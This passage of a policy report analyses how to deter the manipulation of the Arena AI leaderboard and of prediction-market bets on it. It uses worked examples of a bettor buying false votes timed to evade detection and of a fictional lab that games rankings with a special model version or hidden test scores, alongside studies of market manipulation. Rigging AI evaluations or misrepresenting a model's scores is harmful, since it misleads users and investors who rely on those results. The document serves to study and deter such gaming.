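The chance of punishment depends on every step from noticing the gaming to proving it. The expected penalty is that chance multiplied by the size of the penalty, so a 1% chance of a $1 million fine deters a person who weighs only the average penalty as much as a 10% chance of a $100,000 fine. The amounts and probabilities in the next two examples are illustrative.

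### A bettor who buys votes

Carla, the bettor from earlier examples, again holds 20,000 "Yes" contracts that cost her 30 cents each, or $6,000. Suppose that price is about right, so the model has a 30% chance of finishing first. This time she pays someone $2,000 to cast false votes in the last two days before Kalshi checks the ranking, when Arena has little time to detect them and honest voters have little time to dilute them. The votes that get past Arena's filters raise the model's chance to 60%. Carla would now collect $12,000 on average, for an average profit of $4,000 after paying for the contracts and the votes.

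Suppose punishment would cost her $40,000 in penalties, returned winnings and legal fees, a little more than George Santos had to pay. That would deter her only if the chance of punishment were above 10%. At 1%, her expected loss would be $400, so she would go ahead. This calculation leaves out prison, which is possible after a wire fraud conviction and which many people would fear more than any fine.

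A market's trading volume is a poor measure of how much Carla could make, because she can win only what the traders on the other side put up, and her own buying raises the price. If sellers offer 5,000 contracts each at 30, 35, 40 and 45 cents, her 20,000 contracts cost $7,500, and her expected profit falls to $2,500.

Some of the volume may also be fake. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, searched Polymarket's public ledger for groups of wallets (user accounts) that kept opening and closing positions with each other and seldom traded with anyone else. They estimated that nearly 25% of all trading up to October 2025 was wash trading, though nobody knows for certain which trades were genuine. The share varied from 45% in sports markets to 3% in cryptocurrency markets. They gave no figure for contracts on AI models.

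Large profits are still possible when trading is thin. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) cites bets totaling $38,533 on the fall of Venezuela's president that made about $485,000, apparently without moving the price much.

### A lab that wants launch publicity

Alder, the fictional lab, wants to be first on Arena on the day it releases a model. Suppose that tuning a special version for Arena's voters costs $500,000, and that first place would bring in $10 million of extra profit. If regulators had a 10% chance of proving a violation and the fine were $1 million, the expected fine would be $100,000, or 1% of the gain. The fine would have to exceed $95 million to deter Alder.

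Penalties for misleading claims about AI have been far smaller. The three companies in the Cox Media Group case paid a total of $930,000. For a first violation of section 5, Alder might receive only an order to stop.

Bad publicity could cost Alder more than the fine. Suppose testers have a 50% chance of noticing that the model on sale isn't the one that earned the rank, and the scandal would cost Alder $20 million in lost business. The expected loss is then $10 million, which would be enough to deter Alder even if the case never reached court.

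But fear of scandal works only against gaming that outsiders can detect. If Alder instead tests 27 versions and hides 26 of the scores, the chance of exposure might be 2%, and the expected loss from the same scandal falls to $400,000. Fear of scandal is therefore likely to deter model substitution much more than selective disclosure, which is also harder to punish under fraud and advertising law.

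A manager whose bonus depends on a successful launch may care little about a fine that shareholders will pay three years later. The threat of personal punishment, like the prison sentence that business school dean Moshe Porat received, would probably deter that manager more than a larger fine on Alder.

### Whether manipulators respond to incentives

Some of the best evidence comes from bets on Bitcoin. In February 2026, Polymarket introduced a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) compares Bitcoin trading on Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the launch.

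Once people could bet on the result, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each period rose by about 50%. The increase was nearly four times as large when the bet was close as when it wasn't. Part of the resulting price movement reversed within ten seconds, which wouldn't happen if the traders were reacting to real news.

The late trades often decided the bets. Dai and colleagues examined the 10% of periods with the most lopsided trading at the end. When that trading went against a side that bettors had given at least a 90% chance of winning, the favorite lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods. The researchers found 821 wallets that together made $8.2 million from these periods in two months. They identified the wallets by their profits and had no direct evidence of intent, so a few of the owners may have been lucky.

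In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and within a week the average covered the last 60 seconds. A push on the price in the final ten seconds then had a sixth of its former effect. In the 79 days before the switch, 921 suspect wallets made $7.4 million from periods with lopsided trading. In 79 days under the 60-second average, they made $8,000.

Some of that drop probably had other causes. Wallets picked for their past profits will usually do worse later, and a manipulator can open a new wallet. But late trades against a heavy favorite also stopped working for everyone. The favorite lost 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% in normal periods. The manipulation largely stopped when it was no longer profitable, without anyone having to identify the manipulators.

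Wash traders on Polymarket seem to have followed incentives too. Polymarket charged no fees and didn't check identities, and users hoped it would reward active traders with a new digital token. Sirolly and colleagues estimate that wash trades reached nearly 60% of volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose back to about 20% that October. In an email quoted by Beyoud (2025), in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds*, Sirolly linked the peaks to rumors about the token. US law had banned wash trades for decades, but that evidently did little to discourage people with anonymous wallets on an offshore exchange.

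An exchange that inflates its own figures is a closer parallel to an AI lab. Sirolly and colleagues describe earlier research that estimated wash trades made up more than 70% of reported volume on unregulated cryptocurrency exchanges. The earlier researchers suspected the exchanges of trying to climb public rankings.

Bankers responded to the threat of punishment for manipulating LIBOR. Gandhi, Golez and colleagues (2018), in *Financial market misconduct and public enforcement*, used banks' share prices to estimate which of them would gain if LIBOR rose, then checked whether those banks submitted higher rates. They found signs of manipulation up to 2010, when investigations intensified, and none in 2011 or 2012. The signs disappeared even at banks that regulators never punished. The rules for setting LIBOR didn't change until 2013, so new rules can't explain the improvement.

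The banks had good reason to fear penalties for manipulating LIBOR. Nine of them eventually paid nearly $9 billion, and Gandhi and colleagues estimate that the five with the largest penalties had gained about $4.15 billion from their manipulation. But the bankers changed their behavior before the first settlement was reached in June 2012, probably because they knew that investigators were already looking into it. Manipulating LIBOR had broken general laws for years, but those laws hadn't deterred the bankers while nobody was enforcing them.

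Regulators seldom look that closely. In *Stock Price Manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014) studied trades that push up a stock's closing price, as Donald Koch's did. They estimated that traders manipulate about 1% of closing prices on four US and Canadian exchanges, and that more than 300 instances go unpunished for each one prosecuted. At those odds, the penalty would have to exceed $300,000 to deter a trader who expected to gain $1,000 each time.

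People who manipulate prices repeatedly are more likely to be prosecuted. The 184 prosecuted instances in the study came from only eight legal cases, an average of 23 per case. If each instance carried an independent 1-in-300 risk, someone who manipulated 23 closing prices would face about a 7% chance of prosecution. The small number of cases makes the estimates uncertain.

Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found that a 1% increase in a regulator's budget was associated with a 2% fall in manipulation. They also found that manipulators avoided the most heavily traded stocks, whose prices are hard to move, and the least traded, which offer little profit. By the same logic, the most tempting target on Arena is a new model with few votes but an active betting market.

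### Who could catch a cheat

| Who | What they can see | What they can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Votes, accounts and private test results | Delete votes, suspend users and remove models | It sells evaluations to labs |
| Kalshi | Traders' identities and bets | Fine or suspend traders and refer cases to the CFTC | It can't see who voted |
| A rival lab | Public scores and advertisements | Sue for false advertising | It must prove lost sales |
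| Investors | The lab's statements to them | Sue for securities fraud | They need evidence of scienter before they can demand documents |
| Regulators | Almost anything they demand | Investigate, fine or refer for prosecution | They have limited staff |
| A lab's employees | Internal messages and training records | Report what they know | They risk their careers |

Kalshi has the strongest record of investigating. In the first quarter of 2026 it opened more than 150 investigations, made more than 20 referrals to law enforcement and took five disciplinary actions, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Probes Trading Spike After Spotify Detects Song Chart Manipulation*. Those figures cover all its markets, and many of the investigations may have found nothing wrong or may still have been open.

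The CFTC has less capacity than it used to. NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 it had 21% fewer staff than its average over the previous ten years. It brought nearly 80% fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in an average year of the previous decade. The CFTC pursued Santos, a famous person, over less than $20,000, but a stranger who makes $4,000 on a chatbot ranking is unlikely to get the same attention.

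Employees are the most promising source of evidence against a lab, because they can see the messages that prove intent. The SEC and CFTC pay whistle-blowers 10% to 30% of what they collect in cases with penalties above $1 million. The SEC might pay an Alder researcher well for reporting lies to investors, but it wouldn't pay for a report about misleading advertising to customers. Carla's case would be far too small to qualify, but someone who heard her boast might report her to Kalshi, which lets users report abusive trading directly.

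Anonymous bettors are harder to catch. Macey and Enriques point out that a public ledger makes suspicious wallets easy to spot but doesn't show who owns them. If there is almost no chance of identifying the owner, raising the penalty from $40,000 to $4 million adds almost no deterrence. A higher penalty also adds almost no deterrence for a foreign bettor if US regulators can't collect it. An exchange can still refuse to pay out on a suspicious bet, which works against anyone with money left on the platform, wherever they live.

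Foreign labs that sell to American customers or raise money from American investors are easier to hold liable than foreign bettors. A lab that only releases free models from abroad has much less to lose.

### What liability could discourage

The threat of lawsuits could keep AI companies off public leaderboards, though nobody seems to have measured this effect. A lab that enters Arena would risk a lawsuit over its score, and it might avoid that risk by publishing only its own tests in vague terms. The threat would affect small labs most, since a $1 million legal bill matters more to them than to Google. If they withdrew, the public would have fewer independent test results to rely on.

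Honest labs would also face mistaken accusations. Suppose labs have gamed the scores of 20 of the 400 models on a leaderboard, and a statistical test catches 90% of the gamed models but also flags 5% of the legitimate ones. The test would flag 18 gamed models and 19 legitimate ones. Most of the wrongly accused labs would probably win, but only after handing over training records and paying lawyers.

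If competitors could sue, a lab that lost first place might sue the winner to delay the winner's next funding round, or to get documents showing how the winner trains its models. Judges can restrict who sees trade secrets and dismiss weak complaints early, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A law that only a regulator could enforce would prevent such suits, but a busy regulator could let real gaming go unpunished.

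Researchers who test Arena's defenses with false votes could also be at legal risk. Even if prosecutors would never charge one, a university's lawyers might tell its researchers not to run such tests. Studies like the one by Dai and colleagues are safer because they use records of what other people did.

Macey and Enriques similarly argue that a general ban on trading with private information in prediction markets would keep out the people who make the odds accurate. They would punish only those who break a duty to the source of the information. On a leaderboard contract, the best-informed traders are often people who use the models every day. A rule that exposed all of them to liability because they might also vote would make the odds less useful.

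### Making gaming less profitable

Macey and Enriques prefer to stop bad bets before anyone makes them. Life insurance law does this by barring people from taking out a policy on a stranger's life, which could give them a motive for murder. Macey and Enriques would presume against listing contracts whose outcome traders can materially influence, unless safeguards such as position limits or independent verification remove the problem. They don't discuss AI leaderboards, but a contract on a new model with few votes might well need such safeguards.

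The table shows how several remedies would affect Carla's bet, using the same illustrative figures and ignoring the effect of her purchases on the price.

| Change | Carla's expected profit |
|---|---|
| No change | $4,000 |
| A 1% chance of a $40,000 penalty | $3,600 |
| A 10% chance of a $40,000 penalty | $0 |
| Better filters that raise the cost of enough false votes to $6,000 | $0 |
| Delayed settlement, with corrections that cut her chance of winning to 40% | $0 |
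| A limit of 5,000 contracts per trader | A loss of $500 |

The last three remedies work without anyone finding Carla or proving what she intended, but each has weaknesses. She could get around a position limit by betting through friends or on another exchange. Castle, which sells bot-detection tools, points out that a pool of fake accounts can be used for several bets, so the cost per bet may be lower than it looks.

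Delayed settlement helps only if Arena finds the false votes in time and Kalshi agrees to use the corrected ranking, which its current terms don't allow. A week's wait on a monthly contract seems a minor inconvenience for honest traders.

Settling on an average would probably help less on Arena than it did with Bitcoin. The effect of a last-second Bitcoin trade fades within seconds, but a false vote stays in the score until Arena removes it. Carla could buy her votes before a two-week averaging period began and distort the score on every day of it. But she would need more false votes as honest ones came in, and Arena would have longer to catch them.

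None of these changes to betting contracts would deter Alder, which wants headlines. Arena could correct Alder's rank a month later, but few people who saw the launch coverage would notice. Arena would deter Alder more effectively by withholding a rank until the version on sale had collected, say, 5,000 votes of its own. Alder could then no longer use a special version to advertise first place on launch day. Arena might resist, because new models at the top of its leaderboard bring it publicity too.

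Public criticism can also work quickly. Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their study on June 30, 2026, Bloomberg reported on it on July 15, and Polymarket announced its new settlement rule on July 30. A court case would barely have begun in that month, though the timing doesn't prove that the study caused the change.

Arena could apply similar pressure to labs by keeping a public list of every model it removes and the rule the lab broke. The list would not deter anonymous bettors, who have no reputation to lose. Arena would also need to give labs a quick way to respond before naming them, because the harm to an honest lab from a false accusation in launch week could be as large as the gain from a gamed rank.
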